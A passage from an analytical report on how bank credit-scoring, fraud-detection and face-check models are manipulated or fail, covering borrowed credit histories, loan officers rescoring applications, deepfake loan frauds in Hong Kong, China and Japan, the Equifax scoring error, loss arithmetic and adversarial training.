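Lenders can't easily exclude authorized-user accounts. US rules require them to consider accounts shared by spouses (Avery, Brevoort and Canner 2010, *Credit Where None is Due?*), but card companies generally report all authorized users without identifying which are spouses. Credit-score developers therefore have to treat spouses and strangers who paid to be added in much the same way.

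Avery and colleagues simulated the effect of piggybacking on a 0-to-100 credit score that the Federal Reserve had built for research. Scores rose by about 7 points for people at the very bottom and by about 10 for those who started at 4 to 6. Someone with a score of 5 could therefore about triple it without paying any bills. The simulation doesn't show how many people piggyback or whether they later default.

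A newer study, reported by the US personal-finance publication Money, compared young people who had benefited from a borrowed history with others who had the same initial scores but no such help. The researchers concluded that borrowed histories make people look more creditworthy than they are. About 16 per cent of 21-year-olds were authorized users, nearly twice the share in 2010, and their scores rose by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. These points are not on the Federal Reserve's scale, so they can't be compared with the simulated gains.

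Much of this is legal and well meant, as when parents add a child to a card to help her start a credit record. The comparison shows that the borrowed history still makes the score less accurate. It can't completely isolate the effect of that history, because families that add a child to a card may also differ in wealth or in how readily they help with debts.

### Loan officers who try again

An applicant usually makes one application and waits, but a loan officer may be able to enter the figures, see the resulting rating and enter them again. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied this in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, using records of almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications at a large European bank. The ratings used only hard information (facts and figures such as income), not the officer's impression of the customer. The officers' pay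 depended on how much they lent.

The researchers used the number of trials, meaning the number of times an officer scored each application. In an invented example, a bank approves applications that score at least 500. An officer enters a customer's details and gets 488. She lowers the customer's living costs and gets 495, then adds some other income and gets 503. The file that reaches the bank's managers looks like that of any other approved loan, and only the record of earlier trials shows the changes she made.

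Officers sometimes rescore an application to correct a typing error, so extra trials alone don't prove manipulation. Berg and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. With a cut-off of 500, applicants who first score 498 and 502 are almost the same, so typing errors should be about equally common in their files, but the officer has a reason to raise only the lower score. If officers rescored 30 per cent of applications just below 500 and 5 per cent of those just above, typing errors could hardly explain the whole gap.

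The bank also changed its cut-off during the study, which provided a second test. If a bank raises the cut-off from 500 to 520, an application that scores 510 no longer passes, although nothing about the customer has changed. Berg and colleagues found in both tests that officers used more trials to move loans over the cut-off.

Their third piece of evidence is that loans with more trials were more likely to default. False figures would leave the bank with worse loans than the ratings indicate, whereas correcting genuine errors should make the ratings more accurate.

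It is still hard to rule out that some officers changed the figures honestly. An officer may check figures carefully only when the customer has failed, and so correct the errors that hurt customers while missing those that help them. Some entries are also estimates, such as a self-employed customer's income. Suppose an officer can defend three different estimates, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of producing an approval. If she tries them in turn and stops at the first success, the customer has a 66 per cent chance of approval. She has entered nothing that she knows to be false, yet the rating is no longer a fair estimate of the risk. The study can show that officers as a group changed entries to get loans approved, but not what an individual officer believed.

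### What officers are paid for

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied the effects of a lender moving loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The company ran the change as a controlled experiment, which makes it easier to attribute the results to pay than in a study of officers who all have the same contract.

| Outcome | Change under volume-based pay |
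|---|---|
| Origination rate | +31% |
| Loan size | +15% |
| Default rate | +28% |

Together, these changes would almost double the money lent to customers who default, assuming the same number of applications and equal default rates for large and small loans. The figures don't isolate the effect of manipulating a model, since officers may also have judged customers more leniently or encouraged them to borrow more. Officers had more influence on approvals under the new system.

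A lender that replaces its loan officers' judgement with a model still leaves them discretion over the data they enter. At the bank Berg and colleagues studied, the model already decided the rating from hard information, and officers with volume-based pay influenced it through those entries. False entries can also end up in the data used to train the next model, and harm it even if nobody tampers with the labels.

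### How this differs from laboratory attacks

In the FraudBench tests on loan data, the attack could alter every permitted number, but each by only 0.1 standard deviations. People in the field studies seem to make fewer but larger changes. A borrower who overstates an income of £30,000 by 20 per cent changes one number by £6,000. If the standard deviation is £20,000, that is 0.3 standard deviations, which is above the tests' limit. A test that allows two or three large changes to unverified fields would be closer to what a lender faces.

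The laboratory attacks also aim at the model's actual boundary, while the mortgage borrowers chose round numbers they imagined a lender wanted, which may have had no special importance to the lender. Aiming for round numbers is less efficient than a computed attack but easier to detect, because it leaves more cases than expected just above $100,000. Many small changes spread across a file would leave no such pattern, so these studies can't show whether anyone makes them.

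Feedback seems to matter more than technical skill. In Nairobi, people without the formula often changed their behavior in the wrong direction, while loan officers who could see each new rating moved loans over the cut-off. Outsiders can also get feedback if they can apply under many identities. Björkegren and colleagues describe a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. This was effectively a black-box attack, and it needed far fewer identities than the thousands of queries used in some laboratory searches.

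## Incidents, prosecutions and surveys

In most of the best-documented criminal cases, the criminals fooled a classifier that checks faces. They bought or stole someone's identity details, presented an altered face or identity card, and then borrowed money, opened accounts or got into existing ones. Most of the details come from police and prosecutors, who often release them at the time of an arrest, so some of what follows is allegation that no court had yet tested.

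### Two Hong Kong groups

In August 2023, Hong Kong police announced what they called the city's first arrests for using face swaps to take out loans in other people's names, according to the public broadcaster RTHK (2023). The lenders required applicants to upload an identity document and take a selfie in real time. The South China Morning Post reported that the group used eight stolen identity cards, AI-generated images that mimicked the cardholders, and false proofs of address and income.

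News reports disagree about the results of the fraud. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports 54 bank accounts opened and up to 90 loan applications, four of which brought in a total of HK$200,000. Fox News reports only 20 bank accounts but separates the loan applications by method. At least 20 used AI, and one of these produced a loan of about $8,937 (roughly HK$70,000). The other 70 apparently used the stolen cards without a face swap.

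If both sets of loan figures are right, about 5 per cent of the applications with a face swap succeeded (1 of 20), compared with 4 per cent of the rest (3 of 70). The face swap gave the group no visible advantage, although one success is too few to judge by. A refusal does not show that the face check worked, because the lender may have accepted the face and then rejected the borrower on credit grounds, or noticed that the proof of income was false.

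A second group used a different method between September 2024 and April 2025. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*, it merged its members' faces with the portraits on lost identity cards, then uploaded the altered cards with selfies. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that the group sent 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, a success rate of 83 per cent. This rate can't be compared directly with the loan figures from 2023, because account applicants, unlike loan applicants, don't have to look able to repay a debt.

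A merged portrait can resemble two people at once. In the earlier two-number example of face matching, a stranger's selfie at (5, 0) scored 0.60 against the portrait at (3, 4), below the threshold of 0.80. A portrait halfway between them, at (4, 2), scores 0.89 against both. Merging two photographs doesn't exactly average their embeddings, but it should move the portrait's embedding towards the criminal's in much the same way. If the selfies showed the members' own faces, only the document validator could have stopped the applications.

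Police also said that the group laundered more than HK$190 million (US$24.4 million). This money went through 18 accounts held by stooges, 15 of whom the police arrested, and not through the accounts opened by fooling identity checks. The loans and credit cards came to about HK$220,000. The Standard links the 19 falsely opened accounts to at least 14 other frauds, such as telephone and investment scams, that cost victims HK$1.68 million. These accounts therefore seem to have been worth more for receiving stolen money than for borrowing.

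In *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications*, Ma reports eight more arrests over lost identity cards altered with deepfake software. Experts told her newspaper that the banks were vulnerable because they relied on photographs and couldn't verify applicants' personal data during the application.

### Prosecutions in China and arrests in Japan

The oldest of these cases involved a government-run tax platform. From 2018, two people in Shanghai bought personal information and high-definition photographs on the black market and used an app to manipulate the photographs until they passed the platform's face check. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, their shell company then issued false tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million). Their gain or the state's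 loss would be much smaller, because an invoice's face value is not the tax due on it. Shine's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that a court jailed both and fined them up to 70,000 yuan.

Later prosecutions concerned payment accounts. A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swap software to get into 23 victims' accounts. He stole 15,996 yuan (about $2,200) and received four and a half years in prison, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). He was convicted in October 2024 and had breached only one platform, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incident reports. He changed several victims' passwords but made purchases with only one linked bank card, which suggests that passing the face check did not by itself give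 him access to most of the money.

A university student in Changsha bought face-forgery tools online and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups, using generated face videos to pass checks on payment platforms. The thefts from victims' bank accounts exceeded 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026). In Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 such videos for other criminals to use to register false accounts. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) does not name any bank, and the number of videos doesn't show how many passed a check.

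Police in Japan arrested members of a group that used apps to make manipulated or three-dimensional face images, according to the OECD's *AI-Manipulated Images Used to Bypass Facial Recognition in Bank Fraud Scheme* (2026). The images passed online banks' face checks, and the group opened accounts and obtained loans. The OECD labels its incident summaries as AI-generated, so they are weaker evidence than a court record or police statement.

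| Case | Classifier fooled | Method | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from 2018 | Tax platform's face check | Manipulated photographs | False invoices issued | Invoices worth 500 million yuan |
| Hong Kong, 2022–23 | Lenders' face checks | Face swap | One loan from at least 20 applications | About HK$70,000 |
| Nanjing, conviction in 2024 | Payment platform's face check | Face swap | 23 accounts entered | 15,996 yuan |
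| Hong Kong, 2024–25 | Identity checks at banks and payment platforms | Merged portraits on identity cards | 19 accounts from 23 applications | HK$220,000 in loans and cards |
| Japan, reported in 2026 | Online banks' face checks | Manipulated or 3D images | Accounts opened, loans obtained | Not stated |
| Changsha, reported in 2026 | Payment platforms' face checks | Generated face videos | Money taken from bank accounts | Over 50,000 yuan |

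The amounts taken directly from banks and their customers are small, but the table covers only cases in which police caught someone. Criminals who took more or stopped sooner may be missing from it.

None of these cases involved a voice check. The best-known break-in of that kind, at Lloyds, was a journalist's test on his own account.

### The American alert on false identities

US banks must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury. FinCEN (2024) said in an alert of 13 November that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since the beginning of 2023. Criminals had altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal details. Some had opened accounts with these identities and used the accounts to receive the proceeds of cheque fraud, card fraud, loan fraud and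 other schemes.

The alert shows that false identities that banks believed were made with AI passed account-opening checks. It doesn't give the number of accounts or the total loss, and FinCEN itself uses the word "suspected". The increase could also be partly due to banks looking harder, since deepfakes were often in the news in those years.

Banks often found the fakes by reviewing a customer's account-opening documents again, sometimes because of unusual activity on the account. FinCEN's examples of such activity include rapid payments from a new account and withdrawals immediately after a deposit. A criminal who leaves a false account quiet for a year gives the bank less reason to check again, so this method probably misses more patient criminals.

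FinCEN does not separate documents that fooled software from documents that fooled employees. A few of its warning signs do point to attacks on software, such as the use of a webcam plug-in that can inject a prepared video. Others point to attempts to avoid the software, such as when an applicant claims repeated technical glitches during a live check and asks to continue by another method. FinCEN also asked banks to mark future reports with a standard phrase, which would at least make it possible to count them.

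### A cloned voice and a bank chairman

The largest loss in recent reports came from a fraud that, as far as is known, involved no classifier. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using a senior lawyer's cloned voice then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, which relays a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, puts the total at about €95 million ($108 million). Authorities helped recover roughly €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing.

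Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) carries the same Reuters story. The cloned voice only had to convince one man with the authority to move money, though the headline could easily suggest that the bank's technology failed. The case provides no evidence of how well a speaker-verification model would have resisted the same recording. A fraud detector may have scored the transfers, but the reports mention neither a detector nor any attempt to evade one.

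Fideuram lost nearly 4,000 times as much as the second Hong Kong group obtained in loans and cards. In a list of "AI fraud against banks" that included both, the Fideuram case, in which AI fooled a person, would account for almost all of the value. Milan prosecutors have opened at least three investigations into similar frauds, according to the Swedish report *AI-klonad röst fick banken att skicka 95 miljoner euro* by Dagens PS.

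### What banks tell interviewers

The US Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews that officials held in late 2023. The participants included banks of all sizes, trade associations, technology companies, consultants and sellers of anti-fraud software, so the number of banks was well below 42. "A few" of the financial institutions said they had started examining attacks unique to AI. The Treasury gives no exact number, and the participants were not a random sample.

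Most representatives of financial institutions told the Treasury that successful attacks so far had mainly involved social engineering (tricking people) and identity spoofing, though they said some criminals might have experimented with other attacks. This agrees with the criminal cases. But if only a few institutions had begun to study attacks on models, most would have had little chance of recognising one. The interviews are almost three years old, and banks may test more now.

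*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger figure in its summary, which warns of AI-enabled fraud and then reports that about 79 per cent of financial institutions experienced fraud attempts in the past year. The main text makes clear that this figure, from a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, covers attempted or actual payments fraud of any kind in 2024, which would include forged cheques. It therefore does not show how many banks met AI-enabled fraud or had their models attacked. The paper's lead author works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, but the views in it are the authors' own and not the bank's.

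### Figures from companies that sell defences

BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, asked heads of fraud whether fraud attempts against their banks were increasing. Dagens PS reports that 81 per cent worldwide and 98 per cent in Sweden and Denmark said yes, and that nearly all thought AI had made attacks more sophisticated. These are opinions about fraud in general, including calls that trick customers.

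According to the Treasury, 87 per cent of the companies in a Wakefield Research survey had extended credit to synthetic customers, meaning people who don't exist. Deduce, which sells identity-fraud detection, commissioned the survey. A criminal assembles such a person from the details of several real ones, behaves like a good customer to build up a credit record, then takes out large loans and disappears. The criminal can thus create a credit-bureau record from nothing, although an ordinary applicant can't edit one. Of the companies that had lent to synthetic customers, 61 per cent had approached them with an offer of credit. If models chose whom to approach, as they often do, the synthetic customers had got past those models too. But the percentages count companies, not accounts, so a lender with one such customer in a million counts as much as a lender with thousands. The researchers couldn't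 tie the growth of this fraud to AI.

Lim (2025) reports in *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* that more than 70 per cent of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. The article relies on an executive at Ant International, a payments company. These were presumably the worst-affected firms, and the figure includes failed attempts.

Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports claims by a related company, Ant Digital, which sells face checks to banks. Ant Digital says that fakes peaked at 10 per cent of face checks at banks in South-East Asia in 2024. It says that its product reduced this to 4 per cent at the banks it serves, cut the share of checks that the banks blocked from 50 to 3 per cent, and kept accuracy at 99.9 per cent. These figures are inconsistent if they describe the same checks. Of 1,000 checks, 40 would be fake but the banks would block only 30, so at least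 10 fakes would get through and accuracy could not exceed 99 per cent. The company may have measured the figures at different times or in different ways, but nobody can confirm this without knowing its method.

### Why nobody has a reliable count

A bank can report only the attacks it recognises. Suppose two banks each receive 100 fake applications, and the first detects 80 while the second detects 20. The second bank will report a quarter as many attacks, although it missed four times as many. Low reported numbers may therefore mean few attacks or poor detection, and a bank that buys a better detector will seem to face more attacks.

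Banks also have little reason to publish a failure. The Treasury found that financial firms share little information about fraud even with one another, although two US banking associations were trying to change this. The Standard reports how many banks and payment platforms were in the second Hong Kong case but doesn't name them, and the AI Incident Database doesn't name the platform in Nanjing. Other banks that use the same face-checking product may therefore not know that it failed.

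Many reports leave out whether criminals deceived a model or a person, and some don't establish that the criminals used AI. Volny, a Czech news site, concluded in 2026 that demonstrations by researchers at Brno University of Technology document the threat of voice cloning better than police cases do. Czech police mostly don't say whether callers posing as bankers cloned a real banker's voice or just imitated one convincingly.

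According to the same report, Czech banks together caught 62,705 fraudulent attacks from January to July 2026 and saved 8.1 billion koruna, while losses came to 1.9 billion. Banks therefore saved about four-fifths of the money at stake in known frauds. The totals don't separate attacks on classifiers from other attacks.

Errors can also arise when one report cites another. Hong Kong police said a company lost HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 2024 after an employee took video calls from people posing as senior officers (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). Jagtiani and colleagues put the loss at nearly HK$25 million, or $3.2 million, but the headline of the news story they cite gives the figure as $25 million. They probably mistook US dollars for Hong Kong dollars, which made their figure about eight times too small.

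### Attacks computed against a bank's model

None of these cases shows a criminal using a model's gradients to attack a bank's credit or fraud model. Face-swap programs contain neural networks, but the criminals used them to imitate a person and did not calculate what would change a particular bank's score. The closest example of an attack on a credit model is that of the fraudster described earlier, who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's decisions, apparently by trial and error.

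Criminals may not need anything more advanced. The student in Changsha could buy forgery tools online, and the second Hong Kong group opened more than four-fifths of the accounts it applied for. A gradient attack on a loan model would take far more skill, as well as a copy of the model or a good substitute.

Such an attack would also be hard to notice. If someone calculated which three figures to change on a loan application and then stopped paying, the lender would see an ordinary default. If a thief adjusted the payments on a stolen card to pass the fraud detector, the bank would see ordinary fraud that the detector had missed. To find these attacks, a bank would have to keep the rejected versions of applications and payments and search them for small, systematic changes, much as Berg and colleagues did with loan officers' repeated entries.

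## What wrong lending and fraud decisions cost

A lender loses the same amount on an unpaid loan whether the borrower falsified the application or lost her job a year later. Lenders can therefore use their ordinary loss calculations to work out the cost of manipulation, provided someone has measured how many more bad loans the model approves because of it.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked a logistic regression model trained on Lending Club data and cut the share of defaulters it caught from 75.8 to 65.0 per cent. Of every 1,000 applicants who would default, a lender using the model would then approve 350 instead of 242. Suppose each bad loan loses $6,000 and each good one earns $600. The extra 108 loans would cost the lender $648,000, the profit on 1,080 good loans.

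About a fifth of the borrowers in that data defaulted, so a group with 1,000 defaulters would also include about 4,000 people who repay. The table applies the invented dollar amounts to all 5,000 applicants. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that flips a decision, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. The random errors push some figures to their highest or lowest value and swap some categories.

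| Condition | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers approved | Lender's result | Share of approved loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 242 | 3,356 | +$561,600 | 6.7% |
| Gradient attack | 350 | 3,356 | −$86,400 | 9.4% |
| DeepFool | 438 | 3,356 | −$614,400 | 11.5% |
| Random errors | 263 | 3,224 | +$356,400 | 7.5% |

The gradient attack turns a profit into a loss because the margin on each loan is thin. A loan with default probability p earns an average of 600(1 − p) − 6,000p dollars, which is zero when p is 600/6,600, or 9.1 per cent. The attack moves the default rate among approved loans from below that level to just above it. With a profit of $1,000 on each good loan, the lender would break even at 14.3 per cent and remain profitable under either attack, although the extra bad loans would cost just as much.

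The example assumes that every applicant who would default also alters her application. If only one in ten did, the gradient attack would cost the lender $64,800. The lender would make an overall loss only if more than about 87 per cent did. The test also let applicants change their card balances, which many lenders take from a credit bureau. The $648,000 is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. Smaller increases in default are realistic, though. In Agarwal and Ben-David's experiment, paying loan officers by volume raised the default rate by 28 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the gradient attack.

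### A fraud detector that stops more payments

Fraud is much rarer than default, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects far more honest people than there are criminals. In an invented example, a bank handles one million payments, of which 0.2 per cent, or 2,000, are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly stops 1 per cent of genuine payments. Criminals then learn to alter their payments, and detection falls to 60 per cent. The bank can get back to 80 per cent by stopping payments at a lower fraud score, but this raises the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent.

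| Situation | Frauds caught | Genuine payments stopped | Share of stopped payments that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1,600 | 9,980 | 13.8% |
| Under attack, same threshold | 1,200 | 9,980 | 10.7% |
| Under attack, stricter threshold | 1,600 | 29,940 | 5.1% |

The bank stops 19,960 more genuine payments to catch 400 more frauds, or about 50 genuine payments for each extra fraud. If the average fraud is $200, the stricter threshold saves $80,000, so it is worthwhile only if each false alarm costs less than about $4. That might be true if the customer taps a button to confirm the payment. If an analyst had to review the extra false alarms for five minutes each, the work would take about 1,660 hours.

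A general rule covers both examples. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the cheapest threshold for refusing a loan or stopping a payment is

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For the lender, a false alarm means refusing a good borrower and losing $600, while a miss costs $6,000, so the threshold is again 9.1 per cent. For the bank, a false alarm costs $4 and a missed fraud costs $200, so the threshold is about 2 per cent. These thresholds minimise expected cost only if the scores are accurate. An attack makes the scores inaccurate, so the threshold that was cheapest on past data may no longer be the cheapest.

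### Who pays for each mistake

The lender bears the initial cost of a false approval but can pass it on to other borrowers. To recover $648,000 from the 3,356 good borrowers in the example, it would have to charge each of them about $193 more, assuming none of them went elsewhere. Honest borrowers would then pay for the manipulation without knowing it. The lender could instead tighten its approval standards and refuse some good borrowers. With these amounts, stricter standards pay off only if they prevent at least one default for every ten good borrowers refused.

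A wrongly refused applicant may lose a house or a car, or pay more for a loan from another lender. Very little of this loss appears in the first lender's accounts. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the lender $600 and the applicant $1,000. Counting both costs, rather than only the lender's, raises the refusal threshold with the lowest total cost from 9.1 to 21 per cent. A lender that counts only its own money will therefore refuse people it would approve if it also bore their losses. The model in the example refuses 161 of every 1,000 good borrowers even when nobody attacks it.

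When a criminal fools a face or voice check, the account holder loses the money, at least until the bank refunds it. She may also have trouble persuading the bank that she didn't make the payments, since its records show a matching face or voice. A criminal who changes the password, as the man convicted in Nanjing did to several victims, can also lock her out of the account.

A false fraud alarm can also harm customers. One stopped card payment may cause a minute's embarrassment at a till, but a frozen account can hold up wages, rent and every other payment until someone reviews the case. Each may count as one error in a model's false-alarm rate, so two detectors with the same rate can harm customers by very different amounts.

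### An attempt to measure loss under attack

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, tried to measure the financial effect directly. Baviskar is an independent researcher, and the December 2025 preprint is not known to have passed peer review. Baviskar used projected gradient descent to attack a small neural network for credit scoring, allowing each feature to move by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale. The preprint does not name the data set.

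The main financial measure is expected loss, which banks calculate for each loan as

expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the debt the lender would lose after a default, and EAD is the amount owed when the borrower defaults. A $10,000 loan with a PD of 10 per cent and an LGD of 60 per cent has an expected loss of $600.

| Measure | No attack | Under attack | Change |
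|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 15,070.90 | 15,841.35 | +5.1% |
| Loss exceeded 5% of the time | 37,375.8 | 38,141.1 | +2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 53,813.9 | 54,191.6 | +0.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 | +78% |

The losses are in notional units, so only the percentage changes are meaningful. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates. If a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 10 per cent chance of default and 14 of them default, the gap for that group is 0.04. A lender that uses predicted probabilities to set interest rates or reserves needs them to be well calibrated, even if the model still ranks borrowers in roughly the right order.

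Baviskar seems to have calculated the 5 per cent rise in expected loss from the model's own predicted probabilities. The attack aimed to cause errors in either direction. Because good borrowers outnumber bad ones in most loan data, such an attack makes more good borrowers look risky than bad borrowers look safe, and the predicted loss rises even though the same people default. The preprint reports that the attacked model overestimated default among borrowers with high risk scores.

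A loan applicant would instead try to lower the predicted loss. Suppose her true chance of defaulting on the $10,000 loan is 30 per cent, which makes the expected loss $1,800. If she alters her application until the model predicts 10 per cent, the lender records an expected loss of $600. The recorded figure is $1,200 lower, but the real risk is the same. A bank that watched only its predicted losses could therefore see an improvement during the attack and learn of the damage months later, when borrowers stopped paying.

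The preprint's formula for the cheapest threshold appears to swap the two costs. In the lending example, a bank using the formula would refuse only applicants with a default probability above 91 per cent. The error may not have affected the results, because the software found thresholds by trying a range of them. One entry in the reference list also has a row of x's in place of part of the cited paper's number. The rise in calibration error is plausible, but the preprint is weak support for any particular estimate of a bank's losses.

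### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

Wrong scores can harm many people even without an attacker. Equifax is one of the three national US credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing records and sell reports and scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculated scores. According to the *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, some models then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. The fault lasted until 8 April.

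Suppose a model counts late card payments in the past two years, and a customer's only late payment was in June 2019. By March 2022, that payment should no longer count. If the software instead measures back from January 2021, the payment counts again and her score falls. Another customer, who first paid late in June 2021, would benefit because the software would treat that payment as if it hadn't happened yet.

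Equifax's analysis showed that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. In August 2022, Equifax (2022) had said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by at least 25 points. That is compatible with the 139,000 figure because scores moved in both directions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022) and the regulator counted only decreases. If the two figures cover the same people, up to about 160,000 may have had scores at least 25 points too high. Some of them may have received loans that lenders would otherwise have refused or priced higher, leaving the lenders with the extra risk.

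The number of changed decisions is less clear. Equifax said only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision, because lenders also consider factors such as savings and debt relative to income. The CFPB found that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Neither gave a total in dollars.

The CFPB concluded that Equifax had broken its legal duty to follow reasonable procedures for making consumer reports as accurate as possible. It also called the release of "test code" on a live scoring server an unfair practice. Equifax settled without admitting or denying these findings and agreed to pay a $15 million penalty. The penalty can't be attributed to the scoring error alone, because the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* also lists long-running failures in handling consumers' disputes.

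The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* reports Equifax's estimate that about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania who applied for loans or insurance had a negative score shift. Some lenders and insurers charged more as a result. Equifax offered to reimburse these companies if they corrected the prices, and dozens did. Borrowers whose lenders didn't act could keep paying the higher rate. To settle, Equifax paid the state a penalty of $470,000, or about $9 for each affected resident, plus $15,000 in costs.

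In New York, Equifax agreed to pay $725,000 to settle a complaint about roughly 76,000 lowered credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Newsday reports that this included compensation for only some of the people affected. Interest rates are easier to correct than refusals, because the lender can calculate what a borrower overpaid but not what a family lost when the house they wanted went to another buyer.

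### How mistakes enter the next model

Lenders retrain their models on past decisions and outcomes, so a wrong decision can affect later ones even after the fault that caused it is fixed. In an invented example, 1,000 honest borrowers report incomes of about $50,000, and 50 of them default. Another 100 borrowers falsely claim the same income, and 40 of them default. The false claims raise the default rate for that stated income from 5 per cent to 8.2 per cent (90 in 1,100). A model retrained on these results will correctly estimate a higher risk for a stated income of $50,000, but it will apply that estimate to honest applicants too.

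Wrong refusals are harder to correct. The lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so it has no outcome to show that the model was wrong. If the lender approves very few people of a certain kind, it also has little data on whether they repay. A score that overstates an applicant's risk and leads to a higher interest rate instead of a refusal could help cause the default it predicted, because larger instalments are harder to pay.

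Stopped payments cause a similar problem for fraud detectors. At the stricter threshold in the earlier example, the bank stops 29,940 genuine payments. Suppose one in ten of those customers ignores the bank's message and pays another way, and the bank records each unanswered case as fraud. The next training set then contains 2,994 false fraud labels alongside 1,600 correct ones, compared with 998 false labels at the original threshold. A bank that tightens its detector in response to an attack could therefore corrupt its training data more than the criminals did, unless it keeps confirmed and unconfirmed fraud separate.

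In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues describe how this reuse of a model's outputs as later inputs lets small errors grow into lasting ones, but they don't measure how often this happens. Bad data can also persist without retraining. In another mistake at Equifax, a coding error in March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. According to the CFPB, Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. Any model trained on those files in the meantime could have learned from debts that were counted twice.

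### When lenders share a supplier

Equifax held scores on more than 200 million US consumers and delivered over 2.8 billion credit card files to lenders in 2021, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022). One code change could therefore affect many lenders at once. *The Wall Street Journal* named JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally Financial among the lenders that received wrong scores, according to *Scoring Mistake by Equifax Leads to Class Action Lawsuit Investigation*, a page that seeks clients for a lawsuit.

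If one lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, any other lender using the same model, data and threshold will too. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 16.1 per cent of good borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse the same good borrower only 0.4 per cent of the time. If they share a model, data and threshold, the figure is 16.1 per cent. The figure for real lenders is somewhere in between, because even different models often rely on the same credit records.

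Suppose an altered application has a 10 per cent chance of passing the model at each of ten lenders, and each false approval loses the lender $6,000. The combined expected loss is $6,000 whether the lenders share one model or use ten independent ones. But the chance that all ten approve the application, and lose $60,000 together, is one in ten with a shared model and one in ten billion with independent models.

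Even the average gets worse if the attacker can practise. If ten lenders use the same model, five attempts at each give her 50 answers from it, although no lender sees more than five. Once she finds a version of her application that passes, she can use it at the other lenders. Lenders that use different types of model may be better protected, since attacks transferred poorly between neural networks and boosted trees in the contest run by Zaytsev and colleagues.

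A lender that builds its own model is still vulnerable to faulty data. Equifax sold some lenders the incorrect features as well as the scores, and the CFPB noted that scores other companies calculated from those features may also have been wrong. A lender could catch such a fault by comparing two bureaus' records for the same applicants, or by checking each day whether the average score had suddenly moved. The daily check would be better at detecting a mass error than an attack on a few dozen applications.

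A shared supplier can also correct a fault for every lender at once. Equifax repaired its code in about three weeks. But according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, it didn't notify the lenders and insurers whose customers it might have harmed until the summer, when borrowers had been paying the wrong rates for months.

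## How well defences work and what rules require

A bank can train its model to resist altered inputs, or it can change the process around the model so that fooling it gains an attacker less. Adversarial training, the best-studied way to harden a model, pursues the goal that Mądry and colleagues set for a robust model:

min_θ E[ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The parameters θ should keep the average (E) loss low even when each record x undergoes the worst allowed change δ. Training alternates between attacking the model and retraining it, because the retrained model may correctly classify an altered record that it previously got wrong.

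In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues found that such training restored a loan model's performance under the attack used to train it. The manipulation-aware rule tested in Kenya has a similar aim but relies on estimates of how people respond. Applicants may use other attacks, so a lender also needs to know how well the protection works against those.

### Four attacks on a loan model

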